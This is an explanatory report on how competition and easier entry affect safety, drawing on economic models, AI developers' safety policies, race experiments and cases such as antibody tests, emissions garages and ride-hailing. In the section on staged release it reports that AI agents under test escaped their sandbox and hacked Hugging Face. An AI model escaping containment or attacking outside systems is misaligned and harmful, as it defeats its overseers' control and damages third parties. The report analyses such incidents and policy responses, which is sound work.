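A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets the agency take customers from its rivals. Taking customers from rivals adds nothing to the profit of the industry as a whole, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The size of the excess depends on the number of agencies. If their products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, two agencies each aim for 15 percent more safety data than is best for their joint profit, and five agencies each aim for 53 percent more.

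However, on the same numbers, each of the five firms aims for 17 percent less safety data than each of the two, because it sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. If the provider adds nothing, going from two firms to five roughly doubles the industry's total spending on safety but makes every product less safe. A rise in total safety spending after new firms enter is therefore weak evidence that customers are better protected.

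The provider, by contrast, does too little safety work, because the work benefits all the downstream firms and the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, bargaining gives the provider half the gain, and the value of its general safety data for each firm's particular task grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then collects only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off paying it to collect more, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately.

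New downstream firms encourage the provider to invest in safety, because each one is another customer for the same work. With enough of them, the provider may do so much that the firms add nothing themselves. As more firms enter, the safety of each product falls at first, then rises once the provider takes over most of the work. Easier entry for app makers could therefore make a shared model safer, even if each app maker does less.

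These results apply to ordinary mistakes whose cost falls on the seller. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The comparison with joint profit also leaves out harm to consumers, so spending that is too high to maximize joint profit may still be too low for society. In the example, if the agencies paid only a quarter of the accident costs, they would aim for half as much safety data. The main model has a single provider, so it does not predict how competition among providers would affect their spending.

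### When entrants face less scrutiny

An entrant can compete with an incumbent by being less safe if customers, journalists and regulators hold the entrant to a lower standard. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model two companies that each train an AI system on a mixture of examples, some teaching it to perform as well as possible and the rest teaching it to be as safe as possible. Either company damages its reputation if its system is too unsafe, but the incumbent has to meet a stricter limit. This is partly because some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, and partly because the public has more chances to notice a failure in a system with more users.

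Because the incumbent has to use more safety examples, its system performs worse than it could. The entrant can concentrate on performance and so needs less data to match it. If the entrant faces no safety limit, the amount of data it needs changes in three stages as the incumbent's dataset grows. At first, the entrant needs roughly as much data as the incumbent. Then the amount it needs grows more slowly, in proportion to the incumbent's data raised to the power 0.75. If the incumbent collects 16 times as much data during this stage, the entrant needs only 8 times as much. Finally, the amount the entrant needs stops growing, so even an incumbent with unlimited data cannot keep it out.

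Stricter rules for entrants raise this barrier quickly. Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant faces a looser safety limit, which lets it perform somewhat better in the long run. Halving that advantage multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 8, or by about 15 once the advantage is small. (These figures and the 0.75 use an estimate of how quickly language models improve with more data.) Keeping entry easy therefore conflicts with holding entrants and incumbents to equal safety standards.

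Average safety can fall even if no company changes its product. If the incumbent's system causes harm in 1 percent of uses and the entrant's in 3 percent, and the entrant wins 40 percent of users, the average rate of harm rises from 1 to 1.8 percent. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom, but the incumbent in their model never lowers its standard, and safety falls because users move to a less careful company.

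The entrant's advantage may not last. The model covers whether a company can enter but not whether it survives, and a company that attracts many users will also attract more scrutiny. The advantage also disappears if the safest answers are the most useful. Users in the model choose on performance alone, and the advantage would shrink if they also cared about safety.

### Why drug makers do not all cut corners

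A drug company also gains by reaching the market before its rivals, yet races to the bottom on safety are not common in the industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures raise the minimum level of safety a firm needs to compete. They allow for other explanations, such as that trying to stay well ahead may not be the best strategy in a technology race.

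If an authority in the imaginary race for speed set a minimum standard that kept any product with more than a 20 percent risk of failure off the market, all the firms would choose exactly 20 percent, whether two were racing or fifty. They could still compete to be quick, but no longer by accepting more danger.

Askell and colleagues expected all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Many of the harms also fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and some, such as a loss of trust in online information, are too widely spread for a court to blame one company. Little regulation was aimed at AI when they wrote, so their argument about regulation is weaker wherever governments have since set enforceable standards.

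They also note that a firm might race to build a system it considers worse than having none if it expects a rival's system to be even worse.

Firms' interests sometimes differ from the public's in such contests. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war hurts the competing firms but benefits their customers. The contest among Tsoy's downstream firms may be similar, since each spends more on safety than is best for the industry, and customers get a safer product. An agreement to limit that spending would protect profits but harm customers, while an agreement to slow a dangerous race could benefit everyone.

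### Telling which case applies

Rivalry may give an AI developer opposite incentives for different kinds of harm. Business customers soon notice if a model invents facts, and they can switch suppliers, so rivalry should encourage developers to fix that problem. But those customers may never learn that the same model helps strangers commit fraud, and the victims do not choose the supplier. Rivalry could then lead the developer to spend more on accuracy and less on preventing misuse. The questions in the table below therefore apply to one kind of harm at a time.

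When the answers conflict, who bears the harm usually matters most. Buyers who can see every risk may still choose a product that endangers only other people. A firm that will never pay for an accident has little reason to prevent it, even in a market where many firms can succeed, and a large reward for being first makes the problem worse. An enforced minimum standard can make up for bad answers to the other questions, but only if the authority can measure the danger and entrants have to meet the standard too.

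| Question | Rivalry is more likely to improve safety if | Rivalry is more likely to reduce safety if | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The seller pays, through lost sales, penalties or liability | Outsiders bear it, or it is too large for the seller to pay | Past compensation, insurance cover and the firm's assets compared with the worst likely accident |
| Can buyers see how safe a product is? | They can compare products before buying and switch after a failure | They see speed, price and features but not the risk | Independent test results, and whether customers leave after an accident |
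| Does the winner take all? | Several firms can earn well, and customers readily switch to a later product | Most of the reward goes to whoever is first, and the leaders are close together | How long leaders keep their market share, and how far ahead they are |
| Do entrants have to meet the same standard? | The same enforced minimum applies to every firm that could cause the harm | Small or new firms are exempt, escape notice or could not pay a fine | Size thresholds in the rules, and how often authorities inspect new firms |

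## Checking how firms respond to each other's releases

A firm's expectations about its rivals can determine how early it releases. In one of Choi and colleagues' cases, a firm did best to release if it thought its rival was more than 56 percent likely to do so, and to wait otherwise. Both firms could switch from waiting to rushing without any change in the technology or the size of the prize.

A competitive norm is a shared expectation about what a firm does when a rival releases a product. Firms may expect one another to release a competing product within weeks, or to finish their planned tests regardless. A norm is different from an incentive. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and that frontier developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. This gives each developer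 an incentive to hurry even if it doesn't know what the others will do.

### Where to look for a norm

Written policies are the easiest evidence to find. They show what a firm will promise in public, but not whether it keeps the promise when doing so is expensive. Launch decisions show what the firm did, although a release date usually has several causes.

Internal accounts can show why a firm acted. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI began an experiment on a famous mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Such accounts are limited because insiders choose what to tell.

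Criticism from rivals is often the best sign that firms share an expectation. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. The researchers worked for competitors and may have enjoyed making xAI look bad, but people took the complaint seriously only because they already expected such a report. xAI published one the next month.

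### Three norms in technology firms

The best-known norm is to launch quickly and fix problems afterwards. In a letter to investors before Facebook sold shares to the public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg explained the company's saying "Move fast and break things" by arguing that a firm that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. The strongest reason to work this way is that a website's owner can undo most mistakes within hours but can't recover months spent on a feature nobody wants. But Facebook found that repairs slowed it down, and in 2014 it changed the slogan to moving fast "with stable infrastructure".

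In AI, people now use the phrase mainly as an accusation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used it on a podcast in September 2026 to describe how AI companies pursue market share, according to Hindustan Times. His remark is a critic's view of the companies, so it is weaker evidence of a norm than a policy or a launch record.

A more cautious norm is to release in stages and learn from each one. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, so it could watch for misuse before publishing the largest. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the stages are research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), closely monitored use inside the company, and release to outside users. The strongest reason to release in stages is that the firm learns about the harm while fewer people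 are exposed to it, as in Gans's example of releasing to half the users first. A firm that follows this norm does not respond to a rival's launch by skipping a stage.

Staged release protects people only if the early stages are safer than the later ones. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing, which no customer had used, had escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

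OpenAI then slowed down. On 7 August it paused work on Astra, an unreleased model, wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. It did so because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale for hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and needed stronger safeguards.

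OpenAI's pause shows that it does not always match its rivals' pace. But OpenAI had just caused a public incident, so the pause shows only that a developer in a competitive market can hold back when it has a strong reason of its own.

Developers also expect one another to publish a safety report with each model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to release reports on capabilities and safeguards with each launch, according to The Decoder. Many developers publish a general policy on severe risks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

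The strongest reason for firms to publish safety reports is that doing so helps rivals hold back too. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more likely to stop in time if each can quickly see that the other has stopped. A safety report gives rivals some of that information, but only at launch, after the firm has made its decision.

This norm is becoming law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that developers' safety policies became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Once a law requires firms to publish a document, its publication is little evidence of what they expect of each other.

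### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers' policies also cover cases where a rival is less careful. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

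The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. One problem is that each firm judges its own contribution separately. Suppose ten firms relax their safeguards in turn, and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of a severe accident. Each can fairly call its own addition small, but together they add 5 points. Easier entry makes this problem worse because each firm's contribution seems less important when there are more firms.

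OpenAI is not known to have announced that it was using the exception. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may soon change.

Anthropic changed its policy more thoroughly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the change as a decision not to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already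 released one as good.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gets there less directly. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model, if necessary, in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
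- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind. It then delays until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

OpenAI's exception applies when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply when rivals are behind or careful. Neither promise therefore applies if the race is close and even one serious rival is careless. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but without a promise, rivals cannot rely on it to do so.

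Easier entry makes a clear lead less likely, because more firms are close behind. It also makes it less likely that all of a firm's competitors are demonstrably careful. If each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all of them are is 64 percent with two competitors and 26 percent with six.

Anthropic says it made the change because pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It wrote in July 2026 that this situation "has not yet arisen". Ordinarily, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve a risk report on their own. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other firms' models would pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

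Anthropic may now be close to having to apply these rules. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI-assisted research roughly doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold, though it was unsure. The next day it said it had met the threshold based on the models it expects to build, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The promise for a clear leader probably still does not apply, because OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher.

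In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that other firms have little reason to make the commitment if Anthropic cannot. An example from Choi and colleagues supports the objection. In this example, a rival would wait if it saw a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would release early, but it would release if the new policy raised its estimate to 60 percent. Anthropic's argument is stronger if its rivals would have rushed anyway, because a pause would then reduce its influence without slowing anyone else.

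Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, has a softer version of the same idea. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. The passage sets no trigger for lowering these safeguards, but Google could cite it as a reason not to adopt a burdensome one alone. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether Google had acted on this reasoning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

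| Developer and version | What the text permits | Reason given | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, under four conditions | The rival has changed the level of risk | None announced, though OpenAI promised to acknowledge any use |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Proceed without the industry-wide measures unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful | A lone pause could let the least careful firms set the pace | None known; Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen |
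| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No explicit permission to lower safeguards | Some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them | None known, and hard to detect |

### An experiment on copying an unsafe rival

Policies describe what firms intend, so a laboratory race can add evidence about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to act as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

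In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

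Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60 percent, each player gets 59 units if both are always safe. If just one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the prize with a setback risk of under 7 percent and expects about 103 units, while the other gets 8.6. This makes an unsafe choice tempting, but if both players are always unsafe, each expects only 27 units.

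Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose the unsafe option, but found no clear relationship. A group with a 10 percent maximum, added after the researchers saw the early results, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time.

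They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player in an average position who had just played safe, a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe would rise to about 65 percent. In the type of statistical model they had registered in advance, it would rise to 57 percent, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

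Falling behind had a similar but less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, being further behind was estimated to lower the chance of choosing unsafe.

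Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than successful predictions because researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance. If ten unrelated patterns each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, at least one will do so about 40 percent of the time. The players' choices also influenced each other, so a rival's unsafe choice may have been a reply to the player's earlier behaviour. An experiment in which a computer chose the rival's moves at random would avoid this problem.

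Generalizing from these players to companies is an even larger step. The prize was £2, and the total bonus was capped at £5. A developer deciding on a launch has lawyers, a board, and billions of dollars and its reputation at stake, which could make it more careful than the players or more desperate to win. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player, so it leaves out harm to others. Every player also had exactly one rival, so the results cannot show whether competition itself makes people less safe.

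### Adding more players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rivals in a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by having language models play the same game in groups of two to five. Fernández Domingos and Han both worked on the follow-up, so it is not an independent check.

| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 players | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
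| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as rivals joined, and the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players. When everybody plays safe, each player gains 0.33 units per round with three players but loses 0.2 with five, so safety becomes less attractive for a reason unrelated to rivalry.

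The agents may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Instructions also had a large effect, as telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The study is therefore poor evidence about companies, but it does give a reason not to assume that each new competitor must make the others less careful.

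### Telling a response from a coincidence

When firms release models frequently, their launches often fall close together by chance. Suppose a firm has four rivals, each of which releases a model every 15 days, roughly the pace of leading US firms in September 2026. If their schedules are unrelated, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one rival has released something in the three days before any given launch. More entrants raise that chance. A short gap between two launches is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

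The launch of OpenAI's o3-mini shows how to check whether one firm's release prompted another's. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. Those dates suggest that DeepSeek, a newcomer, had pushed OpenAI, an established firm, to release o3-mini early.

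OpenAI had planned o3-mini's launch before R1 came out. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, Altman gave the end of January as the target. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested o3-mini and said OpenAI planned to ship it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January. R1 therefore did not noticeably bring the launch forward, and it cannot have shortened the outside testing, which had already finished.

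R1 may have changed who got access to o3-mini. OpenAI had kept its earlier reasoning models for paying customers, but on 23 January, three days after DeepSeek released R1 for free, Altman announced that people using ChatGPT for free would get o3-mini. Three days is long enough to change an access rule, so this is a likelier response to R1, but OpenAI might have planned free access all along.

The most useful evidence of how a firm responded to a rival's release is the last plan it stated before the rival moved. OpenAI released models an hour after Anthropic released its own on 22 September 2026, but no such plan is public for OpenAI's release. Whether safety suffered depends on how far OpenAI had moved the date, if at all, and which tests it would otherwise have run.

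## Comparing industries and places where entry rules or rivalry differed

The effect of easier entry is clearest where a rule changed on a known date or where similar firms faced different numbers of rivals. For COVID-19 antibody tests and vehicle emissions checks, easier entry or closer rivalry came with lower standards. The evidence on software security and ride-hailing is mixed. Too few firms run driverless cars to draw more than a few firm conclusions from comparing US states.

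### Antibody tests sold before review

On 16 March 2020, the FDA began letting companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, before it had reviewed them. A maker had to check the test's accuracy itself, label the test as the FDA asked and notify the agency. The number of makers that had notified the FDA rose from 37 to 164 in a month.

Shah and Shuren, both senior FDA officials, explained the agency's reasons for the policy in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Researchers urgently needed to know how many people had caught the virus, and a wrong result seemed less dangerous than with a diagnostic test, because nobody was supposed to use an antibody test to diagnose a current infection. The FDA also intended only laboratories with suitable expertise to run the tests.

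Some sellers ignored these limits and falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests, that the tests could diagnose COVID-19 or that people could use them at home. Government scientists independently evaluated tests and found that some performed poorly. On 4 May, the FDA changed its policy and gave commercial makers 10 business days to apply for authorization and submit their accuracy data. It had individually authorized only 12 antibody tests by then.

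By early 2021, the FDA had removed more than 200 antibody tests from its public list, though not all for inaccuracy, since some makers had withdrawn or never applied. In a 2021 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Shuren and an FDA colleague, Timothy Stenzel, called the March policy flawed and wrote that they would not have allowed sales without review if they had known what they later learned.

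Buyers could not easily detect a bad test, because a positive result looks the same whether the test is good or bad. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus. A test that detects 90 percent of past infections and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else gives 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones. A worse test that wrongly flags 15 percent gives the same 45 correct positives but about 143 false ones. A positive result is right about half the time with the first test and about a quarter of the time with the second.

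This case compares the same market before and after a rule change, but other things changed too. Demand for antibody tests was soaring, so many firms would have entered anyway. Almost half of the commercial tests on sale by May were already at some stage of FDA review, which suggests that many makers would have accepted the stricter rule and started selling later. Officials also found more bad tests partly because the government had begun checking them. The case is strong evidence that poor products reached buyers under the loose rule, but it cannot show how many more did than would have under a strict one.

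The FDA had been stricter about diagnostic tests, and that also did harm. In February 2020, laboratories needed its authorization before they could use their own tests for the virus on patients. For most of the month, the only authorized test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many of the kits the CDC sent to state laboratories were faulty. Some university and hospital laboratories had working tests they could not use. On 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing as long as they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

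The virus spread largely undetected during those weeks. Nobody knows how many infections earlier testing would have prevented, because laboratories were also short of supplies and officials had set narrow criteria for who could get a test. The CDC's mistake would have done less damage if a second authorized test had been available when the first failed.

Under the relaxed rules, laboratories that began using their own diagnostic tests still had to submit their data within weeks, while makers of antibody tests had no such deadline until May. The failure of the antibody policy is therefore a better argument against allowing sales with no review than against allowing sales to begin shortly before a review.

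### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State lets private garages test whether cars pollute too much. This is convenient, but it gives garages a reason to be lenient, because a garage that fails a car may lose a customer. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

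Customers wanted leniency because failing a test cost them money, while most of the extra pollution from a car that wrongly passed harmed other people. The owner of a failing car had to pay for repairs, drive about 50 miles so that the car's computer could repeat its self-checks, and return for another test. Owners could get a one-year exemption only after spending more than $450 on repairs.

Garages had a financial reason to pass customers' cars. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract customers by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and they might also take their repair business elsewhere. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and the garage's gross margin was about half of such a bill.

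Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. This estimate compares cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same part of the state. Cars failed 7 percent of tests, so one more rival turned roughly one in 80 failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising as rivals were added, up to at least five.

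That effect is small, and garages are not scattered at random. They may cluster in places where people look after their cars better, or nearby garages may teach one another how to get a car through. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the pattern appeared only where cheating would pay:

- **Older cars.** A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several internal checks. The state tolerated two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
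- **Fleet garages.** Some sites tested only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a city government or a telephone company. They had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely to switch garages, and extra rivals had no clear effect on whether their cars passed.

If neighbourhoods with many garages had better-kept cars, newer models should also have passed more often there, but they did not. Together these checks make fraud the most likely explanation, although Bennett and colleagues inferred it from pass rates without observing any cheating.

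New garages responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did. An additional nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.29 percentage points at a garage in its first year, compared with 0.07 at an older one. Few new garages could risk turning customers away, since 40 percent closed within a year and another 34 percent in the following year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom.

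That conclusion holds only where garages have many rivals nearby. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's. On these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four neighbours, and only 6 percent of sites had that many. Entry led to leniency only when new garages had to win customers from several rivals and could not do it by cutting prices.

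The risk of punishment was low. Inspectors audited every site at least once in 2010, for a total of nearly 7,000 audits, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A garage had about a 2 percent chance of losing its licence that year, at least temporarily. With stricter enforcement, the same number of rivals might have done less harm.

### How fast software makers fix security flaws

Software users generally want security flaws fixed, which gives competing companies a reason to fix them quickly. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that affected several companies' products at once and measured how long each company took to release a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Companies were quicker when a direct rival had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected companies in other markets.

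The effect may be large. In an earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), competition led vendors to release a patch about 52 days sooner, and the threat that someone would make the flaw public led them to release it about 24 days sooner. The later article may have revised these figures.

Web browsers seem to show the opposite. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied security patches for browsers from 2009 to 2018 and found that companies released them faster when the market was more concentrated, though the benefit weakened when one company became too dominant.

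Jo's 2017 draft, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, has a model that explains how fewer rivals could lead to better security. Browsers are free, so companies compete on quality and earn money from each user, mostly through advertising. Each of n companies chooses a level of security, s, at a cost of φs²/2. A share B of users never switch browser, and the rest divide themselves among the companies in proportion to security. If each user brings in revenue a, every company chooses

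s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

If a/φ is 1 and every user is willing to switch, a monopolist chooses a security level of 0, because better security would bring it no new users. Two companies each choose 0.50, and the level falls to 0.47 with three companies, 0.40 with five and 0.30 with ten. If half of all users never switch, each level above 0 falls by about 29 percent, which is why a dominant company with many loyal users may become slow.

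Security falls as more companies enter the market because a security team costs the same however many people use the browser. With two companies, making a browser 1 percent more secure wins it about 0.25 percent of all users. With five, it wins only 0.16 percent for the same cost. In the earlier imaginary market where more rivals made products safer, a firm improved safety by giving up features that would have earned it more from each customer, so the revenue it lost shrank along with its market share.

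The two sets of findings are compatible. Even in Jo's model, security improves when a second company enters the market and starts to decline only with the third. Arora and colleagues also used a different measure, the number of companies that shared a flaw, whether or not they competed for the same customers. Once one company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack products that still have it. This gives every other affected company a reason to hurry, which would explain why even firms in different markets sped one another up. Part of the apparent effect of competition is probably due to this shared risk.

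Other differences between the studies may also matter. Arora and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2003 on many kinds of software, much of which customers paid for. Jo's draft covers 586 flaws, but all in one market where four browsers had more than 80 percent of users. With so few companies, it is hard to separate the effect of concentration from the practices of Google or Microsoft. Companies also got better at delivering updates over the decade, while their market shares were changing.

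Neither study measures how many flaws a company releases. A firm could rush out a careless product and still look good on patching speed. A patch also protects only the people who install it. The WannaCry attack hit computers running Microsoft Windows in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Windows then ran on 87 percent of desktop computers, so a single flaw exposed a great many people. A concentrated market may get patches sooner and still suffer more damage from each flaw.

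If Arora and colleagues' result carries over to AI products that share a model's flaws, the firms that sell them would respond faster because other firms' products have the same flaws. But a firm that rents a model usually can't repair it, so the model's owner would have to make the faster repairs.

### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Uber and Lyft entered a business that cities had long protected by limiting the number of taxis. Their apps let drivers carry passengers in their own cars, and the companies were exempt from the taxi rules or ignored them. Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010, and by the end of 2014 ride-hailing firms operated in 80 percent of US cities with at least 100,000 people.

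*The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) studied road deaths in 2,970 cities and towns from 2001 to 2016, as ride-hailing launched at different times in 1,199 of them. Like Ewens and colleagues' study of cloud computing, it used difference-in-differences, comparing places where the service had launched with places that didn't have it yet or never got it. Road deaths rose by about 3.6 percent after a launch when the estimate allowed for each city's own long-term trend, and by 1.8 percent when it did not. Fatal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles rose by about 2.5 percent. If the whole country had ride-hailing, a 3 percent rise would mean 987 more deaths a year.

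Deaths can rise because people drive more or because each mile becomes more dangerous. There is good reason to expect ride-hailing to increase driving. In New York City, a ride-hailing driver covered an average of 8.6 miles per ride: 2.8 waiting for a request, 0.7 reaching the passenger and 5.1 with the passenger aboard. In a survey of seven large metropolitan areas, only 39 percent of respondents would otherwise have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The rest would have used a train, cycled, walked or stayed at home. On these figures, 100 rides create 860 miles of driving and replace about 200 miles of other car travel.

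Barrios and colleagues estimated that traffic on main city streets rose by about 1.6 percent after a launch, less than half the rise in deaths. Together, the two estimates imply that deaths per mile rose by about 2 percent, but they come from different places and years because the traffic data covered only 99 urban areas and stopped in 2014. More traffic can also make each mile riskier, even if nobody drives worse, because there are more cars to collide with.

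The direct evidence for worse driving is weaker than the evidence for more driving. Crashes rose among newer four-door cars, which ride-hailing companies accept, but not among two-door cars, which they don't. This suggests that ride-hailing cars were involved, but average drivers who drove a lot would produce the same pattern. Barrios and colleagues also found no fall in deaths from drunk driving. That counts against the hope that ride-hailing makes roads safer by reducing drunk driving, but it doesn't show that the new drivers were dangerous.

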